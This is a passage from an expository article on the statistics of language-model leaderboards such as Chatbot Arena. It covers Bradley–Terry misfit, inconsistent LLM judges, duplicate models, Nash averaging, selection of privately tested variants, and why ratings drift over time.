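The target still depends on which models are in the pool. Removing C changes which pairs are averaged, and no weighting of the remaining votes will restore the old result. Adding a fourth model D that loses to A 80% of the time and to B 55% of the time raises A's expected wins to 2.0 and B's to 1.85, which moves A into first place. Giving every pair equal weight is also a choice, since it counts a rarely used model as much as the most popular one and lets a developer who enters several near-duplicates give that type of opponent extra weight.

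Reweighting also needs every pair of models to have some chance of meeting, as the LMSYS derivation assumes. Arena retires models, and according to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, battles against models no longer shown on the leaderboard still count toward the scores of those that are. The pool behind a score is therefore larger than the list a reader sees. If one model was retired before another was released, the two never met, so there are no votes to reweight for that pair. The fit fills such gaps by assuming that differences in strength add up, which is the assumption in doubt.

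Another assumption is that the votes on each pair of models are a fair sample of what users would say about that pair. This can fail if, for example, the prompts change over time and different pairs were compared in different months.

Even when all the premises hold, the correction makes the estimates less precise. In LMSYS's 2024 data, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 had met 3,053 times, but Gemini Pro and Llama 2 13B only 30 times. If the two pairs get equal weight, one vote on the rare pair counts as much as 102 votes on the common one, so a few unusual votes can strongly affect the results. When Arena introduced an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025, it reported wider confidence intervals and warned of more ties as a result.

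Arena's statement is therefore right about uneven sampling within a given pool, as long as every pair of models has been compared, but a model's score still depends on which other models are in the pool.

### Inconsistent judges

A model used as a judge adds its own inconsistencies to any disagreement among users. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured these inconsistencies on AlpacaEval with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

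They measured the problem in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences among three models are not transitive, but it counts slight and severe violations equally. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a 49% preference for A over C counts the same as 0%.

Their other measure therefore compares each preference with the one implied by the other two. For A over B, it converts the preferences for A over C and B over C into log odds and subtracts the second from the first, which gives the log odds that Bradley–Terry predicts. In the example above, the results against C imply that A should beat B only 14% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time. The measure averages the distance between actual and implied preferences over all three pairs, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability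 distributions are.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences among the three models were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% regardless of the gaps in quality. Random verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much better than chance on this test. Its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers, and swapping the order reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts.

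Order effects don't explain all the cycles. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes cyclic even on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of the three verdicts, perhaps because it used different criteria for different pairs. Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced its violations of transitivity by 17% to 44%. Adding a checklist to the instructions helped slightly, but asking the judge to reason step by step produced more violations, even though it made the judge less sensitive to order. Allowing ties increased both the violations and the sensitivity to order.

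Most of this disappears when results are averaged over all prompts. Xu and colleagues then found no cycles among the 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but some win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo (which was also one of the competitors) won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. This mismatch is weak evidence by itself. It would be about 1.5 standard errors if each win rate came from 805 independent yes-or-no verdicts, though the judge's graded preferences and the shared prompts probably make the true standard error smaller.

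*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure for cycles, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but uses a different measure, the share of answers that belong to any cycle among all the answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first. All seven answers then lie on a cycle, so this measure gives 100%, although only one of the 21 verdicts contradicts that ranking and only five of the 35 trios are cyclic. *ELSPR* also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and ties can complete a cycle.

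To reduce these cycles, they then reordered the answers in each one by number of wins, discarded the comparisons that contradicted the new order (about 20% of the data), and fine-tuned a judge on the rest. The judge became more consistent, with the share of answers in cycles falling from 64.28% to 50.50%, but its agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%.

### Comparing every pair, or nearly every pair

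If the sizes of the wins aren't additive, a ranking based on one baseline depends on which model is the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn and got 20 rankings. Only four models held the same place in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. These figures overstate the instability, because two nearly equal models that swap places count as two changes. Saturated baselines probably also cause some of the movement, and they would disturb the ranking even if every preference were transitive.

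They proposed a round robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. As the example showed, this doesn't remove the misfit, but it spreads the comparisons over the whole panel, so no single opponent determines the result. The table compares agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The last column converts Kendall's correlation into the number of model pairs, out of 190, that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

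| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| One baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers fixes 17 or 18 pairs, compared with four or five for the round robin. The correction costs almost nothing, so an evaluator with a limited budget should make it first.

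A round robin requires many matches because a new model must be compared with every model already on the list. Xu and colleagues reduce the number with Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (Swim), which resembles a binary search. After each match, Swim updates the Bradley–Terry strengths and uses them to choose an opponent closer to the new model's level. Adding a model to a list of M takes about log₂ M matches, rounded up, instead of M. That is five instead of 20 for a list of 20, and seven instead of 100 for a list of 100.

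In repeated trials on random subsets of the 20 models, run without the length correction, Swim agreed with the human ranking about as well as the full round robin did, and both did better than a single baseline. But Swim gives each model a different set of opponents, mostly ones close in strength, so if the statistical model is misspecified, Swim's scores estimate something slightly different from the round robin's. The trials suggest that this hardly mattered for these 20 models, but it could matter more on a panel with a few polarizing models like A.

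### Choosing the target first

One response to misspecification is to decide what a score should mean before choosing a statistical model. LMSYS sketched such a score in an appendix to its 2024 paper. The score averages the log odds along every chain of opponents, and it equals the Bradley–Terry strength whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, generalize the idea. They define a score as

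θ = E[F(μ(X))]

where X is a prompt, μ(X) is the table of probabilities that each model's answer to it would beat each other model's, and F is whatever formula turns such a table into scores. The score θ is the average over prompts. They work through three formulas:

- The Borda score is a model's average chance of beating the other models in the pool.
- Rank centrality imagines a user who keeps switching models, and who picks each next model in proportion to its chance of beating the current one. A model's score is the share of time this user spends with it.
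- The Bradley–Terry projection converts the probabilities to log odds and finds the strengths whose differences come closest to them by least squares.

Applied to the example, with the same probabilities on every prompt, the formulas disagree about the winner.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood (rating points, C at 0) | 178 | 204 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry projection (rating points, C at 0) | 198 | 254 | 0 |
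| Borda | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Rank centrality | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Rank centrality puts A first because it gives more credit for beating strong opponents. A user who leaves B goes to A six times out of seven. The Borda score gives as much credit for beating C as for beating B, which favors B.

All of these scores still depend on the pool. Without C, the Borda scores become 60% for A and 40% for B, which reverses their order. Rank centrality, in this form, gives A and B equal scores, because a user with only two models always switches to the other. An evaluator who drops the Bradley–Terry assumption no longer depends on the shape of its curve, but still has to choose which opponents to include.

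One way to estimate such scores is to train a model that predicts preferences and put its predictions into the formula, but the model's errors then carry over into the scores. Frauen and colleagues add a correction based on how far the predictions differ from the actual votes, with more weight on pairs that are rarely compared. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for the Borda scores contained the true values 17% of the time without the correction and 94% with it. For the Bradley–Terry projection, the corrected intervals contained the true values only 85% to 90% of the time. In another simulation, where the Bradley–Terry model was exactly true, an estimator that relied on that assumption was more accurate than the more general method.

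The choice of formula made a modest difference on real votes. The team scored 20 models on 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts, and all three rankings largely agreed with an earlier published one, with the Bradley–Terry projection deviating most. They also note that their estimates become unstable for pairs of models that are almost never compared, and that no correction helps if the missing votes differ systematically from the recorded ones. Arena's reweighting has the same two weaknesses.

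### One ranking for different users

Win rates can't always reveal that users' preferences don't fit one scale. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, users hold ten different rankings, each shared by 10% of them. In both populations, the earlier letter wins 60% of the time in every pair, so Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking for both.

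A user who tries the top three models, a, b and c, will be happy in the second population, because those three include everyone's favourite. In the first population, they are the three models that 40% of users like least. No analysis of the win rates can distinguish the two populations, however many votes it uses, because the populations differ in which preferences occur together in the same person.

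Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard from the theory of committee elections. A set of k models is locally stable if, for each model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every member. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the 33% limit for a set of three, so that set is not locally stable. The set of a, b and f is locally stable because it contains every user's favourite. A ranking is stable if its top k models form a locally stable set for every k, so here f must be in the top three.

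The algorithm builds a set of models in rounds. It picks a few models that serve many users well, leaves those users out of later rounds, and picks more models for the users who are still poorly served. One version produces a ranking by building sets of one, two, four, eight models and so on, and listing the sets in that order.

The formal guarantees are weak at the list lengths people care about. The share of users who prefer an outside model to every model in a set of k is at most about 16/k, or about 64/k for a ranking built by doubling. The 64/k limit is uninformative for a top ten because it is 100% or more for any list of up to 64 models.

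The simulations are more encouraging. They used Arena's top 20 models and simulated users, each with preferences scattered around the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of 20 prompt categories. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test at the top four and top five. With somewhat more scatter, it failed at the top five. Two versions of the new method passed at every cut-off. Bradley–Terry therefore failed at only a few cut-offs, in a population built to have groups.

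Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for groups in the votes themselves, using about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They report that 72% of these votes cancel out because another voter made the opposite choice on the same pair, and that the global ranking gives the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about 11% of votes. Ranking the models separately by language spreads them much further apart. Grok 4, one of the global top five, comes last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages.

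Some of this evidence doesn't support the paper's interpretation. If every user had the same 64% chance of preferring the stronger model, 72% of votes would cancel even without groups that differ in their preferences. Models of similar strength also produce win rates near 50% among people with identical tastes. (The paper puts the chance that Arena's top model beats the one in 50th place at 53%, but the 50-point gap it cites implies 57%.) The separate rankings can use as few as 50 votes to estimate the strengths of up to 52 models, and with so little data the estimates will spread widely by chance. Such a fit will also closely match the votes it was fitted to, and the paper judges the language rankings on those same votes. Random groupings did produce smaller spreads than languages did, which supports a real effect if the groups were of similar size.

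The proposed remedy is a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. The global ranking covers 21% of votes, and a portfolio of five rankings covers over 96% at the same threshold. This is not strong evidence for five kinds of user, because the measure is very easy to satisfy. A ranking with wide gaps between models and its reverse would together cover every possible vote. Five random orderings with wide gaps would cover about 97% of votes, because each vote has only a 1 in 32 chance of contradicting all five.

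A fairer test would choose the ranking before seeing the vote, for example by the language of the prompt, and score it on votes not used to fit it. Language is a reasonable basis for the choice because models plainly differ in how well they write Hungarian or Tamil. The global ranking is also weighted heavily towards English, which accounted for 77% of Arena's early conversations, according to LMSYS.

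Moondra and colleagues also extend the idea from rankings to models, and report that a portfolio of six models covers twice as many votes as the global top six. Because the public data doesn't identify voters, they have to guess what each voter would think of models that the voter never saw. For the same reason, they can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from changes in one person's votes. The method of Haghtalab and colleagues would avoid the guessing, but it requires each user to answer a series of comparisons chosen based on earlier answers, and the number of comparisons grows with the length of the list.

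## Duplicates, model families and selected variants in the panel

A pool can contain the same model more than once. A ranking method is robust to duplicates if adding a copy of one model never changes the order of the others. Neither win rates nor Bradley–Terry ratings are robust to duplicates.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A beats both of the others and leads. Now suppose someone adds more copies of C to the panel, and every pair is compared equally often.

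| Copies of C | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 60.0% | A ahead by 25 points |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | tie |
| 3 | 67.5% | 70.0% | B ahead by 16 points |
| 10 | 69.1% | 76.4% | B ahead by 59 points |

A leads B by 20 percentage points in their direct comparisons (60 to 40). But B does 10 points better than A against C, so two copies of C in the panel cancel A's lead and a third reverses it. As in the earlier example with two winners, this can happen only because the results don't fit a single scale.

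### Near-copies

Public leaderboards have few exact copies of models but many near-copies. A developer may enter two checkpoints from one training run, or the same model at low and high reasoning effort, and different groups may enter fine-tuned versions of the same open-weight base model. These models often behave similarly, so an opponent that does well against one tends to do well against the others.

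A near-copy counts more when it keeps more of the original's pattern of results. If A beats a fine-tune of C 70% of the time and B beats it 75% of the time, B's advantage is five points instead of the ten it has against C, so the fine-tune counts as half a copy of C. Adding two such fine-tunes to the panel alongside C brings A and B level, and adding a third puts B ahead.

An operator who knows which models belong to the same family can give each family the weight of a single opponent. If each of the three copies of C gets a third of the weight, A is 25 points ahead again. But families are hard to identify. Hays and colleagues point out that a platform may not have access to a model's parameters, and that a developer could change a copy slightly to escape detection.

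Near-copies can distort a ranking more than exact copies when the method ignores the size of a win. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, has used such a method, called the mean win rate. It measures how often a model's score on a test exceeds another model's, averaged over tests and opponents. Suppose model D scores higher than model E on four tests out of ten. D's developer then adds a checkpoint that scores slightly lower than D on all ten. D's mean win rate is now 70% (40% against E and 100% against the checkpoint), while E's stays at 60%. An exact copy would only have tied with D. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, credit Perlitz and colleagues (2024) with showing that many models that are only slightly weaker can inflate a model's rank under this metric.

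### The cyclic component and Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits a table of results into a part that ratings can express and a part they can't. It first converts win rates to log odds, which in the example are 0.405 for A over B, 0.847 for A over C and 1.386 for B over C. A model's rating is the average of its log odds against every model, including a zero against itself, which gives 0.418 for A, 0.327 for B and −0.745 for C. The differences between these ratings make up the transitive component of the table.

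The remainder, the cyclic component, is 0.315 (55 rating points) on every pair in the example. A does better against B than the ratings imply by that amount, as does B against C and C against A. There is no actual cycle, since A beats both B and C. When each model appears once, these deviations cancel in every model's average. With three copies of C they don't, and B gains as much as A loses.

One response is to model the cyclic component directly. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo gives each competitor a few extra numbers that describe how it interacts with particular opponents. In a test with three Go programs, it predicted the correct favorite in all three pairings, while ordinary Elo did so in one. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that these ratings can still be manipulated by adding copies.

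Nash averaging changes the weights on the opponents instead. It takes them from a game in which two players each choose a mixture of models and field one model drawn from it. The payoff is the log odds that the first player's model beats the second's. A mixture is an equilibrium if no other mixture has positive average log odds against it. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one. A model's score, called its Nash average, is its average log odds against the equilibrium mixture.

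In the example, A beats both B and C more than half the time, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. The Nash averages are 0 for A, −0.405 for B and −0.847 for C, which correspond to win rates against A of 50%, 40% and 30%. C has no weight, so adding any number of copies of it leaves the scores unchanged. If someone copies A, the copies share A's weight and every score stays the same.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Adding a second copy of C puts B 400 rating points above A in a plain average. Nash averaging gives A and B a third of the weight each and each copy of C a sixth, and all four models score zero.

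This robustness has a drawback. In the first example, only results against A count, so B's 80% win rate against C is ignored. If C won 41% of its comparisons with A instead of 30%, it would rank above B despite losing to B four times out of five.

The weights can also change abruptly. If A's win rate against B falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, B beats both of the other models, and all the weight moves from A to B. C's score then falls from −0.847 to −1.386, or 94 rating points, although none of C's own results has changed. With 500 votes between A and B, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.2 percentage points, so noise alone could move the weight back and forth. Balduzzi and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium computed from slightly wrong data is nearly unbeatable on the correct data, and they acknowledge that the equilibrium itself can change abruptly. They also warn that the method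 takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to want different weights.

### Ratings that include the prompts

Prompts can have duplicates too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats an evaluation as a game with three players. Two pick models and try to beat each other, while the third picks prompts and scores more when the two models' answers differ in quality. A model's rating is how much a player would gain or lose by always picking that model instead of playing the equilibrium strategy.

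Games like this can have many equilibria. The usual way of choosing one favors mixtures that spread weight evenly, and it treats each copy of an option as a separate option. If one of two options appears three times and the other once, an even spread gives the first three quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how similarly the options perform and adjust the spread so that exact copies share one option's weight.

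They tested this on 17 models' answers to the 500 prompts of the first Arena-Hard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen because Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on them. It fell well down the Elo ranking by the time they had added 250, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking. Near-copies of prompts carry no such guarantee, though the rankings degraded gradually. (Gemini's first place may owe something to a judge that prefers its own answers, but both methods used the same verdicts.)

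The same data suggest that model families affect scores. In a variant of the method, each of the top three models gained most from opponents in its own family. Liu and colleagues speculate that developers release models that compare well with their own earlier or smaller ones. If so, keeping a developer's older models in the pool gives its new model slightly easier opponents. The evidence is thin because the panel included only two Gemini models.

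*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose a single equilibrium. It uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator proposes a choice for every player and no player can gain by ignoring the proposals and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average gain from always fielding it instead of following the proposals, which is at most zero. The method finds an equilibrium that makes these gains as low as possible. Several equilibria may meet this condition, but they all give the same ratings, and adding exact copies of a model doesn't change the ratings.

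Four models tied for first on results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each did particularly well on some tasks, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini. A tie is a fair description of models with different strengths, but someone choosing one to buy still needs to know which tasks matter.

Ignoring copies of prompts is harder to justify than ignoring copies of models. Counting ten thousand requests for help with a cover letter as one is right if they come from a single developer trying to raise its score, but it throws away information about what users need if they come from ten thousand people. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* similarly objects that a method that ignores copies of tasks cannot give an important task more weight. Voting theorists want methods to be robust to copies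 of candidates, and Liu and colleagues concede that ignoring repeated votes would go against the spirit of voting theory. They extend the requirement to prompts anyway because anyone can submit a prompt any number of times.

Neither method is ready to replace Arena's ratings. Both need results for every model on every prompt or task, but an Arena prompt usually goes to only two models. Liu and colleagues also expect difficulty with more than a few tens of models.

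### Copies as extra lottery tickets

A second copy on a live leaderboard also collects its own votes, so its rating has its own random error. Hays and colleagues show that this makes submitting copies advantageous even if every voter follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a rating has a standard error of six points, the higher-rated of two copies scores on average 3.4 points above their true level, and the highest-rated of five scores seven points above it. Nash averaging doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers copies with identical results, and two samples of votes are rarely identical.

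Adding a copy also changes the competition, because every other model is now compared with it. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The extra chance to get lucky then outweighs it for any model with a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking its developer cares about. In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

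Larger simulations used Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. One extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average in the rankings for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, where pairs had more votes. The gains also mostly disappeared for the best and worst models, which have fewer close neighbors to overtake.

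Ranks can change easily because many scores are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and such upsets affect a rating more than expected results do.

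The figure mostly measures how close the two models were. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing two surprising losses raises its rating by roughly 0.3 points, while the standard error is about five, so only a lead that was already negligible can disappear this way. Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in basketball results, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. On MT-Bench, which had six models and expert raters, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. They attribute this greater robustness to the expert raters and careful questions, but a wider gap between the top two models would have the same effect.

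Confidence intervals reduce the problem but don't remove it. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings in which models with overlapping intervals share a place, and found cases where a model was no longer the sole leader after a few votes were dropped.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. The platform fits Bradley–Terry as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, and the one it ranked first scores 1480 while the other scores 1500. Both end up with 1480. If the scores were reversed, both copies would keep their scores. Either way, the developer's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, so entering a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a high score.

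The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, no developer can gain more than a small amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whatever rankings the developers submit. In the simulations, adding copies produced almost no gain on average, though some models still rose by about two places.

The accuracy of the ranking, however, depends on how accurately developers rank their own models. If their rankings are correct, the largest error in any score can't increase. But if a developer wrongly ranks a 1450-point model above a 1500-point one, the better model's score falls to 1450, no matter how many votes it has. A developer may also have a reason to misreport. If it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one that could win the open-weight ranking, it may rank the open-weight model first so that an unlucky score for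 the closed model can't lower the open-weight model's score. In simulations with random errors in the developers' rankings, the method still beat the current one until the errors became very large.

Two variants address these weaknesses. One applies the developer's order only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so enough votes can override it. The other corrects each ranking separately, which removes the reason to misreport but may put two models in different orders on different rankings. Neither variant stops a developer from entering copies one after another and placing each new one at the top of its list until one scores high by chance.

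(You-Rank-We-Rank also leaves the first example unsolved. If three copies of C enter and C's developer ranks them honestly, B still overtakes A.)

### Private testing and two very different estimates

A developer can get the same advantage by testing variants privately on Arena and releasing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how common this was in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Between January and March 2025, they sampled 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs.

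"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for the best of ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points for the best of 20 in its main text. Arena replied that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the variants really differ, since the two sides nearly agree on the gain from luck alone. The expected gain from picking the highest-scoring variant is the standard deviation of the variants' measured scores, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of variants. For normally distributed scores, the factor is 1.54 for ten variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. If the variants are identical, their scores differ only by luck, and with 3,000 votes each the standard deviation is about 6.3 points. The best of 50 then gains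 about 14 points. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 in an appendix, using an approximation that overestimates the gain.

A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than the gap between first and 20th place on Arena in March 2026. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanies Arena's side of the dispute, correctly objects that the chosen spread determines the result. The 100-point figure is therefore not an estimate of what happened on Arena. The 11-point figure is not a full estimate either, since developers test variants because they expect them to differ. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in another of Singh and colleagues' calculations, the best of 50 gains about 47 points.

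Singh and colleagues also ran a small test with real models. Two identical entries of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. The result supports both sides, because the scores are consistent with the models being identical, but chance still separated them in the ranking. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

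Arena and the technical note argue that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point if the developer then releases that variant, since Arena's voters do prefer it. But the winner may suit Arena's voters without being better at much else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that Arena-Hard differs from Arena because it uses fixed prompts and a model judge. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving on a broad knowledge test.

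A ranking that compares the best of one developer's 27 attempts with another developer's only attempt partly measures the number of attempts, even when both follow the same rules. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows.

Fresh votes shrink the part of a selected variant's gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between variants. If Arena combines 3,000 test votes with new ones, the 11-point gain from luck falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about one point after 27,000. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Leaving the test votes out of the public score, as Hays and colleagues suggest, would remove the gain from luck immediately. Singh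 and colleagues want Arena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. With three variants, selection would add only about 18 points even if the variants had a standard deviation of 20 points.

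## What happens to ratings when models enter and leave

A model's rating might fall from 1400 to 1370 over a year even though its name stays the same and its developer announces no change. With about 5,000 votes, the standard error is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Five other explanations are more plausible, and different evidence would identify each.

### Five ways to lose thirty points

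A model's rating may have dropped because the scale's zero point moved. Suppose a leaderboard sets the average of its 100 models at 1000. The operator retires 20 models that average 850 and adds 20 that would average 1000 on the old scale. The average rises to 1030, so the operator subtracts 30 points from every rating to bring it back to 1000. If this is the cause, every surviving model loses exactly 30 points and the gaps between them stay the same.

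Arena avoids this problem by tying its scale to a single model. Huang and colleagues report that it fixes the score of Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open-weight model from 2023, at 1,114. New models can no longer shift the scale by changing the average, but if voters come to like Mixtral's style of answer less, its score stays at 1,114 and every other model's score rises. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a study of votes from April to July 2025, therefore goes too far in claiming that the fixed score makes scores comparable across time.

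A second possibility is that the opponents changed. This wouldn't matter if the Bradley–Terry model described the votes exactly, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes between related models are more lopsided than it predicts. After adjusting for differences in prompts, the gap in log odds is about 1.37 times the predicted gap for two versions of a model, 1.25 times for two sizes, and 1.13 times for other models from the same lab. Launch timing doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gap is 0.99 times the predicted one for unrelated models that entered within 14 days of each other.

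Suppose a new version of a model is 60 points stronger than the old one, judging by their results against other models, but wins their direct comparisons as if it were 82 points stronger. If a third of the old version's votes come from those comparisons, the old version's rating falls by about seven points. Arena's reweighting would make the fall smaller, because the new version would count as one opponent among many. To test whether new opponents caused a model's rating to fall, an analyst can look at the opponents it met in both years. If its win rates against them haven't changed but its rating has fallen relative to theirs, the new opponents are responsible.

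The rating method affects how much a new model changes the other models' scores. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which rates models by having them debate exam questions, added a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to a panel of 11 models. Under TrueSkill, a system that updates ratings match by match and tracks how certain each one is, DeepSeek V3 fell from 492.0 to 489.4 and GPT-4o moved by only 0.4. Bradley–Terry scores moved much more. TrueSkill's smaller changes don't show that it was more accurate, because after many matches it changes a model's rating slowly whether or not the rating is right.

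The prompts or the voters may also have changed. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that writes poor Russian would lose points over that period without changing. An analyst can check for this by estimating the model's strength in each language and weighting the results by last year's language proportions. If the drop disappears, the mix of prompts explains it.

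A change in who votes is harder to correct for, because public vote data rarely identifies the voters. Arena's video leaderboards used to count votes that members of a Discord community cast on other people's prompts. Arena noted in March 2026 that, since the move to its own website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

Even a site's interface can change its votes. In May 2025, LMArena launched a version that lets people continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that are given the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes in the new version came from the second round or later. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. LMArena also found that the Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous answer came from another Gemini model.

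Some apparent changes in Arena's prompts come from changes in how LMArena labels them. The share of prompts labeled as instruction following fell sharply after LMArena replaced the model that assigns the labels. On a small test set, the old labeler found 88.6% of the true cases, but only 56.6% of its labels were correct. The new one found 69.8% of the true cases, and 88.6% of its labels were correct. If those rates hold for all prompts, the switch alone would cut the labeled share in half.

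The model itself may have changed behind the same web address. In 2023, OpenAI's service automatically switched from the March version of GPT-4 to the June version, and Arena counted both as one model. When LMSYS separated the votes for the two versions, the March version had 1201 points and the June version had 1152. LMSYS considered whether Arena's users had changed over the summer, whether the comparison was unfair because the March version had never been compared with newer models, or whether people really preferred the March version.

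LMSYS brought the March version back and matched it against newer models and its successor. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well. The standard error with that many votes is about 11 points, so a 49-point drop should have been visible. The test was good because the same voters judged both versions at the same time.

*Arena AI Model ELO History*, a hobbyist's website, charts ratings over time to expose what it calls hidden "nerfing" of models after launch. But a rating can fall for any of the reasons described here. Bradley–Terry ratings are also slow to show a real change, because they treat old and new votes alike. If a model with 20,000 votes suddenly gets 60 points worse, its rating will have fallen by only about 30 points after another 20,000 votes. Fitting separate ratings to the votes from before and after a suspected change would reveal it much sooner. For an open-weight model,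 anyone can also run the original weights on the same prompts and compare the answers with those from the hosted version.

Finally, the operator may have changed the scoring rules. This is the easiest cause to test, since an analyst can apply the old and new rules to the same set of past votes. Outsiders can do this too, using the ranking code and votes that LMArena has released.

### The condition for a finite rating

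Retirement also raises the question of whether the votes determine a rating at all. Ford found the condition in 1957. As Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the estimates are finite if and only if, for every way of splitting the pool into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once.

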